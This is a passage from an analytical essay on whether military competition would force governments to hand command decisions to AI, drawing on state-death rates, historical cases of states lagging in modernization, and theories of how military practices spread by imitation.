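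Others are more pessimistic. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, describe a "catastrophic collapse" of the norms against force, with President Trump's threats to take territory as a leading example. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, write that three of the five permanent members of the Security Council seem willing to abandon the ban on force, but they consider a wholesale collapse of existing norms implausible. They also note that no member of the United Nations has disappeared through conquest. This is consistent with Fazal's four cases, because South Vietnam never joined, Kuwait regained its independence, and Afghanistan and Iraq kept their seats while foreign troops occupied them.

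*Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) examines several ways recent events could unsettle borders, including the growing power of states that want to redraw them. But most of the world's borders have been settled for decades, and neighbours seldom dispute a border again after that long. Disputes that are already violent could get worse even if few new ones start.

Ukraine is mixed evidence. It is a buffer state that a much stronger neighbour tried to absorb, as Fazal's first finding would predict. It also withstood the initial assault, which fits the weak link between power and survival. Foreign weapons and sanctions on Russia helped, as did national resistance, which the Kremlin had badly underestimated. Such resistance also helps to predict which conquered states regain independence, as about half of the states that died violently since 1816 have done. But Russia took land by force,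 and if it keeps that land with foreign recognition, other governments may conclude that conquest can work on a smaller scale.

### What the death rates imply

If a practice lowers a state's yearly risk of dying by s, the share of states using it takes 4.39/s years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Suppose states that keep humans in charge die at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and delegating to AI halves that risk. Then s is 0.0025, and the shift takes about 1,760 years.

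The historical rate before 1945 happens to be very close to this invented one. One death every three years among about 65 states, a third of today's number, is 0.51 per cent a year. Since 1945, there have been four violent deaths in roughly 12,000 state-years (about 150 states on average, over eighty years), or 0.033 per cent a year. The European figures are net declines in the number of states, so they only roughly indicate how many died.

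| Basis for the death rate | Deaths per year | Years if delegation halves the risk | Years if delegation removes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1816–1945 (Fazal) | 0.51% | 1,700 | 860 |
| World since 1945, violent deaths only | 0.033% | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| Europe, 1500–1918 (Tilly) | 0.50% | 1,800 | 880 |
| Europe, 1490–1790 (Abramson) | 0.067% | 13,000 | 6,500 |

Even if the pessimists are right and states again die as often as they did in the nineteenth century, delegation would take many centuries to become general through the deaths of states that refuse it. At a far higher rate, with a quarter of the states without AI command dying every decade and no others dying, the shift would still take about 150 years.

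Errors in the data could shift these numbers considerably without changing the conclusion. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, identify 363 states since 1816, including a hundred new cases, and show that older lists left out entire state systems in the nineteenth century. Colonial armies presumably destroyed many of the missing states, so the true rate before 1945 may have been higher. Tripling it to 1.5 per cent would still leave a wait of nearly 600 years if delegation halved the risk. Excluding the half of violent deaths that were later reversed would lower the rate. Halving the risk is itself a generous assumption, because power made little difference to survival in Fazal's data.

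State deaths can change the mix of states slowly and still pose a serious risk to any one country. At the rate before 1945, a state had roughly a 23 per cent chance of dying within fifty years, and a buffer state's chance was higher. A government could reasonably have spent heavily to reduce that risk, so fear of death could have driven policy. At the rate since 1945, the fifty-year chance is under 2 per cent, which makes that fear a much weaker reason for policy in most countries today, though perhaps not in Ukraine's neighbours.

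The calculation counts only state deaths, so it leaves out defeats that a state survives, as well as copying and differences in growth. A country that lost a war because its officers decided too slowly might survive but lose a province, pay an indemnity, or get a new government that hands the army's planning to AI within a year.

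## What happened to states that fell behind in military modernization

The worst penalty for falling behind in military modernization is state death. Loss of territory comes next, then loss of autonomy, as when foreigners set a country's tariffs, hold their own courts on its soil or collect its taxes. A milder penalty is loss of rank, when a state keeps its land and independence but no longer counts as a great power. Some states that fall behind suffer no visible penalty. This order is rough, because a government might mind foreign control of its customs houses more than the loss of a thinly populated province.

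The table applies this scale to seven states that lagged behind a dangerous rival. States fall behind gradually, so the starting dates are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably move several of them by decades.

| State | Lag counted from | First serious penalty | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland-Lithuania | 1717, cap on the army's size | Territory, 1772 (55 years) | Death, 1795 (78 years) |
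| Ottoman Empire | 1739, last big success against Austria | Territory, 1774 (35 years) | Death, 1922 (183 years) |
| Qing China | About 1700, European lead in guns | Territory and autonomy, 1842 (about 140 years) | Much more territory, 1860 (about 160 years) |
| Korea | 1868, start of Japan's reforms | Autonomy, 1876 (8 years) | Death, 1905 (37 years) |
| Siam | 1842, Britain's defeat of China | Autonomy, 1855 (13 years) | Territory, 1893 (51 years) |
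| Japan | 1603, end of its civil wars | Autonomy, 1858 (255 years) | None worse |
| Ethiopia | 1896, victory over Italy at Adwa | Death, 1936 (40 years) | The same |

### Why the laggards paid, or didn't

Poland-Lithuania is the clearest example of a state that fell behind militarily and was destroyed. In 1717 its parliament capped the army at 24,000 men, while Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 by 1740. The army stayed small more because of politics than because of ignorance of modern war. A single deputy could veto any law, including a tax, and Russia worked to preserve that veto. Geography also contributed to the country's destruction, since three strong neighbours could agree to divide it instead of fighting over it. A reforming parliament later voted for an army of 100,000 and abolished the veto, but these reforms helped bring on a Russian invasion in 1792 and the second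 partition that followed.

The Ottoman Empire declined for much longer. In the eighteenth century, over 77 per cent of its army was cavalry, against under 27 per cent in France, according to *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman 2012). It repeatedly lost land to Russia, yet Britain and France fought to protect it in the 1850s. Debt then reduced its autonomy, and from 1881 foreign creditors collected some of its taxes directly. It collapsed after joining the losing side in the First World War. Its old-fashioned armies explain some of the early losses, but nationalism among its subject peoples, its debts and its choice of allies in that war explain much of the rest.

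China fell behind even though it was often at war. By Hoffman's figures, it fought foreign enemies in 56 per cent of the years from 1500 to 1799, slightly more than France or England. Without the wars against nomads, the figure drops to 3 per cent. Guns were little use against horsemen who had no cities to besiege and could ride off into the steppe, so mounted archers were the better choice. Preparing for nomads left China badly prepared for the British navy, which nobody in 1700 had much reason to expect. Internal division made things worse, and the Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps twenty million people between 1850 and 1864. China later bought German-built battleships larger than any ship in Japan's fleet, but still lost the war with Japan that began in 1894.

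Korea suffered soon after it fell behind Japan. Japan forced an unequal treaty on it in 1876, only eight years after starting its own reforms, and took control of Korea's foreign policy in 1905. Korea's army was weak, but the country also lay between China, Russia and Japan, its court was split into hostile factions, and no outside power would defend it.

Siam also lay between empires, but it survived because Britain and France each preferred a weak Siam to a common border, whereas Poland's neighbours chose to divide it. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave Siam's central region alone. By then Siam had given up control of its tariffs to Britain, and had given up Laos to France after French gunboats reached Bangkok. Siam's kings also reformed the army and the administration, but their forces probably could not have beaten France.

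Of the states that fell behind, Japan lagged longest, for two and a half centuries, and suffered least, with about fifty years of limited autonomy. Hoffman explains that Japan stopped improving its guns because the Tokugawa shoguns had defeated every domestic rival and lacked the navy needed to invade the mainland. Foreign warships arrived in 1853, and unequal treaties then limited Japan's control of its tariffs. Japan imported weapons, instructors and institutions, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and regained control of its tariffs in 1911.

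Ethiopia had no arms industry when Italy invaded, but Emperor Menelik had bought modern rifles and artillery abroad, some from Italy itself. At Adwa his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force less than a fifth as large, helped also by its numbers, the terrain and Italian mistakes. The imported weapons helped keep Ethiopia independent for forty years, until Italy returned with aircraft and poison gas and Ethiopia lost its independence for five years.

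### States that left the competition

Rendall points out that Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, like Sweden, left great-power competition and survived. But Russia took Finland from Sweden in 1809, and Spain lost Cuba and the Philippines to the United States in 1898. France annexed the Netherlands in 1810 and Germany occupied it in 1940, though both times it was independent again within five years. Germany also occupied France in 1940, when France was still a great power, so staying in the competition did not guarantee protection. The four states' lasting losses were mostly rank and colonies.

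Rulers may also have cared less about losing than the theory requires. Hoffman finds that no major European monarch lost the throne through defeat in a foreign war between 1500 and 1790, although ministers did lose their posts. Kings gained the glory of a victory while their subjects bore most of the losses from a defeat, which helps explain why kings fought so often. Europe's main powers were at war 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600.

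### The dispute over European conquest

The historian Geoffrey Parker argued in *The Military Revolution* (1988), and again in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022), that military competition within Europe gave Europeans the power to conquer other continents. If he is right, falling behind has carried an enormous penalty at least once. In his account, European states had to respond to one another's artillery, new fortresses, larger armies and volley fire by massed musketeers, and the resulting changes also gave them an advantage over everyone else. Parker argues that by 1775 this had let small groups of Europeans control more than a third of the world's land.

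Hoffman thinks competition alone can't explain the lead. Eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and lively markets, and its rulers quickly adopted new weapons, but the inventions mostly came from the West. Hoffman's answer is a model of war as a tournament. Two rulers can fight for a prize worth P. Each must pay a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a tax system, and each faces a political cost, c₁ or c₂, for every unit of resources taken from unwilling subjects. The chance of winning equals a ruler's share of the total resources that both put in. If c₂ is the higher cost, both rulers choose to fight only when

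P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

When two rulers face equal resistance, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost for both to fight. When one faces three times the resistance, it must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost. Otherwise that ruler stays out, as the Dutch often did in the eighteenth century. When both fight, their total spending is P/(c₁ + c₂), where P is the value of the prize and c₁ and c₂ measure the resistance each ruler faces. Each unit spent gives a chance of a useful discovery, and rivals copy the best discovery before the next round. Western Europe had frequent wars, high spending, enemies against whom guns worked and easy access to each other's inventions. Hoffman argues that nowhere else in Eurasia had all four without interruption.

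Hoffman also considers a penalty d for a ruler who stays out and fails to defend the realm. With this penalty, b in the condition becomes b − d. If d is as large as b, the condition always holds and nobody stays out. This makes precise the claim that rivalry forces states to act, and shows how much it depends on the size of d. For AI, d would be what a state loses by keeping human commanders, and b would include the political and practical difficulty of replacing them.

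The political scientist Jason Sharman rejects this account for the period before industrialisation. *Myths of military revolution* argues that the features of Europe's military revolution were missing from its expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas, where Europeans advanced by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states. Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, which Kinkel (2019) reviews favourably, develops the point. Cortés had several hundred Spaniards, but his defeat of the Aztecs owed much to thousands of local allies and to imported diseases. In North Africa and eastern Europe, where European states did send large professional armies against the Ottomans, they lost more often than they won. Sharman adds that states that copied European methods often became easier to conquer than those that fought irregularly.

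Sharman is persuasive about Mexico and the caution Europeans showed in China and Japan, but goes too far on India. By the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any Indian ruler and controlled the sea, and both advantages helped it destroy Tipu Sultan's Mysore in 1799. Mysore had modernised its army and tried to build a navy. Its defeat fits Sharman's point about copying, but it fits equally well with the view that Europe had an advantage in money and ships.

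The two sides disagree much less about the years after 1800. Kinkel accepts that industry gave Europeans a real technological advantage from then until about 1950. Their share of the world's land rose from 35 per cent in 1800 to 84 per cent in 1914, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Western military dynamo developed*. Most of the penalties in the table date from that period. A lag that had been harmless for a century or more became dangerous within a few decades, once steamships and factories let distant rivals exploit it. People who worry about AI can fairly say that the shoguns could not have predicted the arrival of American warships in 1853 from the two quiet centuries before it.

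### Better-equipped states that lost

Paraguay had done much of what competition is supposed to reward, and its losses came from defeat by three neighbours rather than from backwardness. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* describes a state that had more capacity than its enemies, mobilised more for war, and nearly forced Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay to surrender after the battle of Curupaití in 1866. Paraguay lost the war of 1864 to 1870, along with much of its population and a good deal of land, but it survived as a state. Its gap in state capacity with Argentina opened over the following decades. Schenoni argues that defeat disgraces the politicians, officers and officials who built up the state, and that their opponents then let it weaken. Miguel Centeno, whom Schenoni quotes, counts Paraguay among the states that war practically eliminated.

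France's defeat in 1940 is even harder to explain by a lag in equipment. France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, and many of them had thicker armour, though its air force was weaker. Germany won in six weeks, which surprised most German planners. The French had spread their tanks thinly and sent their best reserves into Belgium, away from the main attack. France was a great power again by 1945, largely because of its allies.

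Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) offers a general explanation for such results. Biddle reports that the usual measures of national strength predict the outcomes of wars no better than a coin toss. Even the closest forecast of American losses in the 1991 Gulf War was more than double the real figure, and most were over ten times too high. Biddle argues that since about 1918, success in land war has depended mainly on how armies use their forces. The best method, which he calls the modern system, combines cover, concealment, dispersal, suppressing fire, independent small units, and reserves held in depth. An army that masters this system can survive very lethal weapons that would easily hit an army that hasn't.

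*Transformation* (Owens, 2006) describes how Biddle tested his theory, first on three operations that should have favoured theories based on numbers or technology. In Operation Michael in 1918, German troops broke through British lines with few tanks. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, the British had masses of tanks and aircraft but failed to break out of Normandy. The third was the Gulf War. Biddle also ran statistical tests and computer simulations. When he corrected Iraqi tactical mistakes in a simulated Gulf War battle, American losses rose sharply although the American equipment stayed the same. Owens objects that the German army fought better than its enemies in both world wars but lost both, because the Allies had more of everything and Germany made bad strategic choices. This objection limits the theory to battles and campaigns, since the richer side can still win a long war.

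Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) finds that armies with more inequality between their ethnic groups did worse in war. Lyall scores each army's inequality from 0 to 1, based on how far the state treats its ethnic groups as full members of the political community or discriminates against and represses them (Wavell Room, 2021). The data cover 825 cases of a belligerent fighting in one of 250 wars, compared with 337 cases and 85 wars in the older standard dataset (Strange Matters). More unequal armies were more likely to lose more soldiers than they killed, to have large numbers of soldiers desert or defect, and to use violence against their own troops to make them fight.

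Internal repression as well as inferior weapons contributed to the Mahdist state's defeat in Sudan. Britain destroyed its army at Omdurman in 1898 with machine guns and modern rifles. But nearly two-thirds of the Mahdist soldiers came from groups that their own ruler had repressed, Lyall says in EGAP's *Q&A with Members*. A review in the Yale Review of International Studies adds that Mahdist commanders chose a massed frontal attack partly to prevent desertion. Even a united army would have suffered terribly if it had made the same charge against British machine guns.

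Equality doesn't guarantee success either. Alexander Downes notes in *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021) that about a quarter of the armies in the least unequal group, 119 in all, lost more soldiers than they killed. By another count, 99 of them suffered mass desertion. Downes also suspects that rulers who fear other ethnic groups are more likely to exclude them, so the threat to the ruler may be the deeper cause.

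Biddle and Lyall both weaken the link between technology and victory, but their work affects the case for delegation differently. If good decisions matter more than good weapons, as Biddle's theory implies, then an AI system that made better decisions than human officers would help an army more than new tanks would, which supports the argument from rivalry. But the theory also implies that delegating would do more harm if the system decided badly or the army hadn't been trained to use it. Lyall's findings suggest that automation could appeal most to repressive governments, since drones don't desert. But such a government could replace its infantry with machines and still make every important decision itself.

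### Choosing cases by their outcome

To learn how dangerous it is for a state to fall behind in military modernization, we have to count the lagging states that survived as well as those that didn't. People remember Poland because it lost its independence. Anyone who studies only such states will usually find something backward about them, and may conclude that backwardness caused their fall. Suppose 10 of 100 lagging states lose their independence, compared with 5 of 100 states that keep up. Lagging states would make up two-thirds of the states that fell, even though 90 per cent of lagging states survive.

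Schenoni describes a related mistake, in which scholars assume that the states that disappeared must have lacked the large armies and efficient bureaucracies of those that survived. Knowing the outcome also affects whether people judge that a state had fallen behind. If France had held out in 1940, historians would probably describe its army as cautious and well equipped.

The cases here deliberately include states that break the pattern, such as Siam and Paraguay, so the share of them that escaped can't be used to estimate the share of all laggards that did. But the cases do disprove the claims that lagging always led to a state's death and that keeping up always prevented defeat.

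### Which penalties could force a government to delegate

The threat of state death, of losing a major province, or of losing as much autonomy as Korea did could plausibly compel almost any government to keep up with its rivals. The threat of losing rank puts pressure only on great powers and states that want to become one, and even a great power can give up its rank and go on governing itself, as Spain did.

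The delay before penalties further limits the threat. The median wait for a first serious penalty in the table is 40 years, while defence ministries may plan weapons twenty years ahead and elected politicians mostly think about the next four or five. Only Korea and Siam were penalised within fifteen years, and in each case the stronger power wanted a treaty and had gunboats nearby.

AI could shorten the delay between a state falling behind and being attacked, perhaps enough for a lag that began this year to become dangerous within one long-term defence plan. But part of the delay in past cases had little to do with technology, because an attacker also had to persuade other powers to stay out. Attackers have also become worse at judging their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut find that states which started wars won over 70 per cent of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945.

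Japan modernised by buying ships and founding staff colleges, and Ethiopia under Menelik II did so by buying rifles. Both left the decisions to their officers, so their success is weak evidence about whether a threatened state must let AI command.

Some governments might prefer to keep humans in charge for now and copy their rivals if delegation works in battle. Japan beat China within thirty years of beginning its reforms, and software might spread much faster than battleships did. The plan fails if the leader can keep its systems secret, or if the first war ends before anyone can copy them. Poland's example suggests that a neighbour may also attack a weaker state because that state has begun to catch up.

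## How military practices spread by imitation

Conquest and unequal growth spread military practices slowly, so if most of the world's armed forces delegate decisions to AI within the next decade or two, it will be mainly because governments copied one another. Whether rivalry forced them to delegate depends on why they copied.

A government may copy another army because it fears losing a war, or because it wants what other modern states have, much as newly independent countries used to want a national airline. It may also take weapons and advice from a patron, a stronger state that protects or supplies it, and adopt the patron's methods too. Fear of defeat fits the argument that rivalry forces states to adopt AI well, but a state that buys AI to impress its neighbours could have chosen not to. Patronage is an intermediate case, because a client that refuses its protector's equipment may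 risk losing the protection.

These motives should produce different patterns of copying. If states copy out of fear, frightened states should copy sooner than safe ones, imitate recent winners, and put most of their effort into whatever matters in battle. If they copy for appearances, safe states should copy too, and states should prefer impressive equipment to spare parts and training. If they follow a patron, clients of the same patron should end up with the same equipment and change it when they change patrons. Officials' statements are weak evidence of motive, because almost everyone who asks for a defence budget says the country is in danger.

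States can also become alike without copying anyone, if a useful technology reaches them all at about the same time.

### The Prussian army in South America

Resende-Santos (2007) makes the best case that states imitate other militaries out of fear. The evidence comes from Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all set out to copy the Prussian army in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. South American officers had mostly admired the French army until Prussia beat it in 1870 and 1871.

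Chile went first, hiring a German training mission in 1885. It had just defeated Peru and Bolivia and taken land from both. According to a review by Andrew Kirkendall, quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the war still showed Chileans how badly their army needed reform. The new land also left Chile less secure because its neighbours became more hostile, and war with Argentina seemed close.

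Chile copied many foreign military practices. Resende-Santos traces the changes in its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff (the trained officers who plan for war in peacetime). Chile opened new military academies in 1887, bought 100,000 Mauser rifles in the 1890s and made military service compulsory in 1900, according to *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*. Chile also sent 130 officers to train in Germany.

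Argentina kept its old army for another decade. Resende-Santos finds that a lack of money wasn't the reason, since the economy was growing by about 5 per cent a year. Argentina hired its own German mission in 1899 and introduced conscription in 1901, in a period when it nearly went to war with Chile several times. Brazil was slower still. Its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was, but civilians distrusted the military, and Brazil's state governments blocked conscription.

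Dall'Agnol (2024) explains in *Threat, Development and Innovation* that Resende-Santos measures threat by combining a state's relative military power, its geography, its adversary's offensive capabilities and its chances of finding allies. Chile had three hostile neighbours, so by this measure it should have been the first to imitate, and it was. The theory also allows for a threatened state to innovate, enlarge its existing forces or carry on as before.

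Three countries are too few to separate the effect of foreign threats from that of wealth. Exports from South America grew almost tenfold in real terms between the early 1870s and the late 1920s, and Chile and Argentina could afford reforms that Bolivia and Paraguay couldn't. The new armies were also useful against revolts at home. Major revolts fell from about 45 a decade before 1900 to 21 a decade afterwards, though coups stayed common. *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* still attributes the reforms mostly to foreign threats, and the timing in Argentina supports this, because the country had money well before it had a German military mission.

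Copying the winner doesn't explain every choice of military model. Peru hired French officers in the 1890s, although France had lost to Prussia, perhaps because Peru's enemy Chile already employed Germans. Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela learned the Prussian system from the Chilean officers they hired.

It is also unclear how much of the Prussian system South American armies actually adopted. Ryan Grauer's *Moderating Diffusion* (2015) argues that to adopt a foreign doctrine, an army needs a lot of information about the parts outsiders can't see, and that powerful opponents inside the army can cut off this information. *The Grand Illusion*, by William Sater and Holger Herwig, argues that Chile adopted only the most superficial parts of the German system, which didn't suit the country, and ended up with a large but ineffective army. Resende-Santos calls Chile's copying successful. Chile never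 fought a major war with its new army, so there is no battlefield result to test either view. But Bolivia, which had hired a German mission in 1910 and later put a German general in command, lost the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935 to Paraguay, a country with about a third of its population.

If Sater and Herwig are right, Argentina spent heavily to match an army that was weaker than it looked. The case therefore supports the claim that fear makes states copy much more strongly than the claim that states must copy to survive. For fourteen years Argentina had no German mission while a hostile neighbour had one, and it lost no war because of this.

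### How the citizen army became the model

A state that copies a winner also has to decide why the winner won. In the nineteenth century, European states stopped hiring foreign soldiers and filled their armies with their own citizens, a change usually explained by citizen armies fighting better. Avant argues in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) that a small professional army, open to foreigners, was a workable alternative. Britain fought well with such an army against Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal.

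Prussia had been moving towards that alternative when Napoleon defeated it at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Prussian reformers blamed the defeat on the lack of committed citizen soldiers, although at Auerstedt the Prussians outnumbered the French by almost two to one and were dreadfully led. The Duke of Brunswick wasted time arguing for a cautious defence, the princes insisted on separate commands, and the king refused to use spies, which he thought beneath him. Conservative officers reasonably concluded that Prussia needed better generals and more training, but they lost the argument. Prussia built a citizen army, and the country's later victories made that army the international model. By the 1870s, British politicians argued only about how to adapt it to Britain.

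Avant compares six periods in France, Prussia and Britain and finds that serious reform happened only after a military failure, and only where the ruling coalition was divided over military questions. Britain lost the American colonies but changed little, because its ruling class agreed about the army. Prussia had plenty of reform plans before 1806 but no defeat to help the reformers. All six cases fit this pattern, perhaps too neatly, because it is easier to see that a coalition was divided once we know it gave way.

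Avant also questions the idea that the international system selects efficient practices. What works for one state depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend on how they interpret earlier wars. If they misinterpret those wars, other states may still have to copy the practices they adopt. Once every large state has a mass army, for example, a state with a small one may be in danger, even if they would all have managed well with small armies.

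Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, attribute the rise of mass armies more to railways than to imitation or new ideas. They studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that armies did not grow significantly across these countries after the French Revolution of 1789. Armies grew after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, because trains made it possible to move and feed millions of men. Countries with more railways mobilised more soldiers. Since governments might have built railways in order to mobilise, they also predicted each country's railway network from those of neighbours that weren't great powers, and got similar results. Armies shrank again once states had precision weapons such as cruise missiles.

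This explains the size of armies better than it explains who served in them, so Avant may still be right about the mercenaries. But it is a good reason not to assume that every shared practice was copied. If AI is as useful to armed forces as railways were, most will adopt it whether or not they are watching one another.

### Weapons as symbols of statehood

Dana Eyre argues that governments acquire weapons partly because a proper state is supposed to have them. Eyre (1997), in *The very model of the major modern military*, examined the spread of supersonic aircraft, battle tanks and independent air forces after 1945. The usual explanations were national security, domestic politics and manipulation by the superpowers. Eyre found that a country's ties to the wider world also mattered. The more a country took part in world culture, the more it acquired the standard modern military, which Eyre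 compares to a flag. With the sociologist Mark Suchman, Eyre argued that governments associate advanced weapons with modernity and sovereignty, whatever the weapons' use in war. However, a well-connected country also meets more arms dealers, so salesmanship may explain some of what looks like a wish for status.

Still, some purchases are hard to explain otherwise. Thailand commissioned an aircraft carrier in 1997 and retired the carrier's last jets within ten years. *Status Inconsistency in Non-Democratic Regimes and the Import of Major Weapon Systems* (Johnson and Shreve, 2023) starts from the observation that states regularly import major weapons they don't need for security at home or abroad. *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?* likewise finds that many arms transfers don't follow the balance of power, and looks at what they signal. Even nuclear weapons may spread for reasons other than security.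 Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) calls the focus on security as the cause "dangerously inadequate".

Theo Farrell's work shows that Ireland copied a military model that didn't suit it. Irish guerrillas had fought the British Empire to a settlement by 1921, and any likely invader would again be much stronger than Ireland, so guerrilla war was the obvious way to defend the country. The new state instead built a small, poorly equipped version of the British army, which could not have stopped Britain or anyone else. Farrell attributes this to Irish officers sharing an international idea of what a professional army looks like. But two other pressures pushed Ireland towards the same kind of army. The government had just fought a civil war against its own former guerrillas and had good reason not to train more, and Britain supplied its weapons.

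Ireland and Thailand count against the strong claim that states must copy others to survive. Both survived with forces of doubtful military value, which suggests that other states were not exploiting their poor choices. A practice could spread among such states for decades without making them any safer.

### What it takes to copy an innovation

Even a threatened state can't copy everything. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, notes that states often copy the leading powers late or only in part, and attributes this to differences in their ability to extract resources from their own societies. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, gives the most detailed theory of what copying requires. He calls the requirement adoption capacity, meaning the money and organizational flexibility that a state needs to take up an innovation.

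In this theory, a state first learns that an innovation exists and roughly how it works. To adopt it, the state must pay for it, which is less expensive if civilian industry already makes most of the equipment. The state must also change its recruiting, training and operations, and adoption is harder the more these have to change. Armed forces handle such changes more easily if they spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly, and are too young to have accumulated many rules and entrenched interests. A state that can't afford the innovation or make the changes may join an ally that can, look for a cheap way to counter the innovation, or give up that kind of competition. How widely and quickly the innovation spreads depends on how much money and organizational change it requires across all states.

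| Innovation | Demands on the adopter | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships, from 1906 | Very high cost, but navies already fought with battleships | About ten more navies by the end of 1914 |
| Carrier warfare, from 1918 | Very high cost and a reorganized navy | Three large carrier fleets by 1941, and mainly one since 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Very high cost at first, but less reorganization | Ten states in just over sixty years |

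Most navies responded to carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead. The fact that few states adopted a technology therefore doesn't mean that the others were unable to adopt it, or that they suffered for not doing so.

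Brazil found it easier to buy modern ships than to reform its armed forces. It was slower than Argentina and Chile to reform its army, but in 1910 it had a modern battleship before France, Russia or Italy did, because it could order one from a British shipyard. The government had not reformed the navy that had to run the new ships. That November, sailors on Brazil's two new battleships mutinied against flogging and turned the guns towards Rio de Janeiro. By then, Argentina had ordered two battleships in reply, and Chile later did the same.

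Money helps with expensive innovations, but Horowitz argues that rich states often do badly when an innovation requires major reorganization, because their bureaucracies are too rigid. Smaller organizations can then overtake them. His example is suicide bombing, which costs little but changes how a group recruits, trains and keeps its experts. Older groups that had succeeded with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, didn't adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Ideology and the need for local support surely contributed to that difference too.

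Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have also become harder to imitate. Germany had its own version of Britain's new battleship within about three years. China needed much longer to produce a rival to the American F-22 fighter, despite access to foreign technology and a very active espionage programme. They attribute this to modern weapons having far more parts, which interact in ways that engineers learn to manage only through long experience that stolen blueprints don't include. Their argument seems right about jet engines, which delayed China's fighter for years, but China now makes its own engines for it, so the difficulty protected the United States only for a time. This difficulty also weakens the argument from rivalry, since a state can hardly be forced to copy something it can't make or buy.

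### Copying AI and copying delegation

An AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter jet. A state can download a freely released model, buy access to a commercial one or steal the files, and the copy will work as well as the original. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military tool on Llama, a model the American company Meta had released publicly. Gilli and Gilli's arguments still apply to the sensors, secure networks and classified data that a model needs before it can direct a battle.

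The hard part of delegation is reorganizing command. Armed forces have to decide which orders an AI system may give, train officers to notice its mistakes, and settle who is to blame for them. Of Horowitz's cases, suicide bombing is a closer parallel than carriers or nuclear weapons, because it too costs little but requires a large organizational change. If the parallel holds, AI software will spread quickly, but armed forces will delegate command to it slowly and unevenly, and the largest won't necessarily lead.

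This prediction has a gap, because only careful delegation requires reform. A headquarters can easily delegate badly by installing a targeting system, changing nothing else, and letting tired officers approve whatever it recommends. Rivalry might therefore spread careless delegation much faster than a form that wins battles.

Governments also see more of a rival's announcements than of its practice. Chinese planners can read the Department of War's January 2026 order to become "AI-first", but they can't easily see how many decisions American commanders leave to software. They could copy the announcement and delegate very little, or take it literally and delegate more than the Americans do. And if a state with AI commanders wins a war because its enemy was badly led, other states may credit the AI, as Prussian reformers credited the French citizen soldier.

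Fear of a rival is the explanation that best fits the United States and China. The two states can do each other the most harm, and each compares itself with the other. In 2023 the United States announced its Replicator programme to field thousands of autonomous drones against China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, though this was more innovation than imitation. Chinese military writers studied American AI projects closely, and China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligent" forms. But China also wants a "world-class" military by mid-century, and might want AI for that purpose whatever the United States did.

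The motives of middle powers look more mixed. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the American Maven targeting system from Palantir, so its members will get American methods along with the software, although fear of Russia made them readier to buy. India had a serious military reason to invest in AI after fighting China on their border in 2020. Yet its defence minister unveiled 75 AI products in 2022 to mark 75 years of independence, a number chosen to match the anniversary rather than a military need. King's College London's *A realistic defence for emerging countries* advises such states to imitate less, and warns against air forces organized around "symbolic prestige".

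Almost all of this evidence is about acquiring AI, which states can do for any of these reasons while their officers still make the decisions. A better test would compare exposed states, such as Taiwan and Estonia, with safer ones, such as Portugal and New Zealand. If fear drives delegation, the exposed states should leave more decisions to AI, and sooner. If the safer states publish the same strategies and buy the same software but leave decisions to their officers, fashion and salesmanship can explain the purchases but not the delegation.

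## The security dilemma and pressure from feared rivals

A state may hand decisions to AI because it expects a rival to do so, even if no state has yet lost a war by refusing. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* how such expectations can push even peaceful countries into an arms race. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe and prompts them to respond. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain could not build a navy strong enough to protect its shipping without also threatening every country that had a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

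Jervis compares the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will.

Suppose two governments would both rather keep officers in charge. Let q be the chance, in one government's view, that its rival has delegated. Let L be what the government loses by not delegating if the rival has, and c what it loses by delegating if the rival hasn't, for example through accidents. It does better to delegate when

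q > c / (c + L).

If L is nine times c, a 10 per cent suspicion that the rival has delegated is enough to justify delegating. If L and c are equal, the government should wait until it thinks the rival is more likely than not to have delegated.

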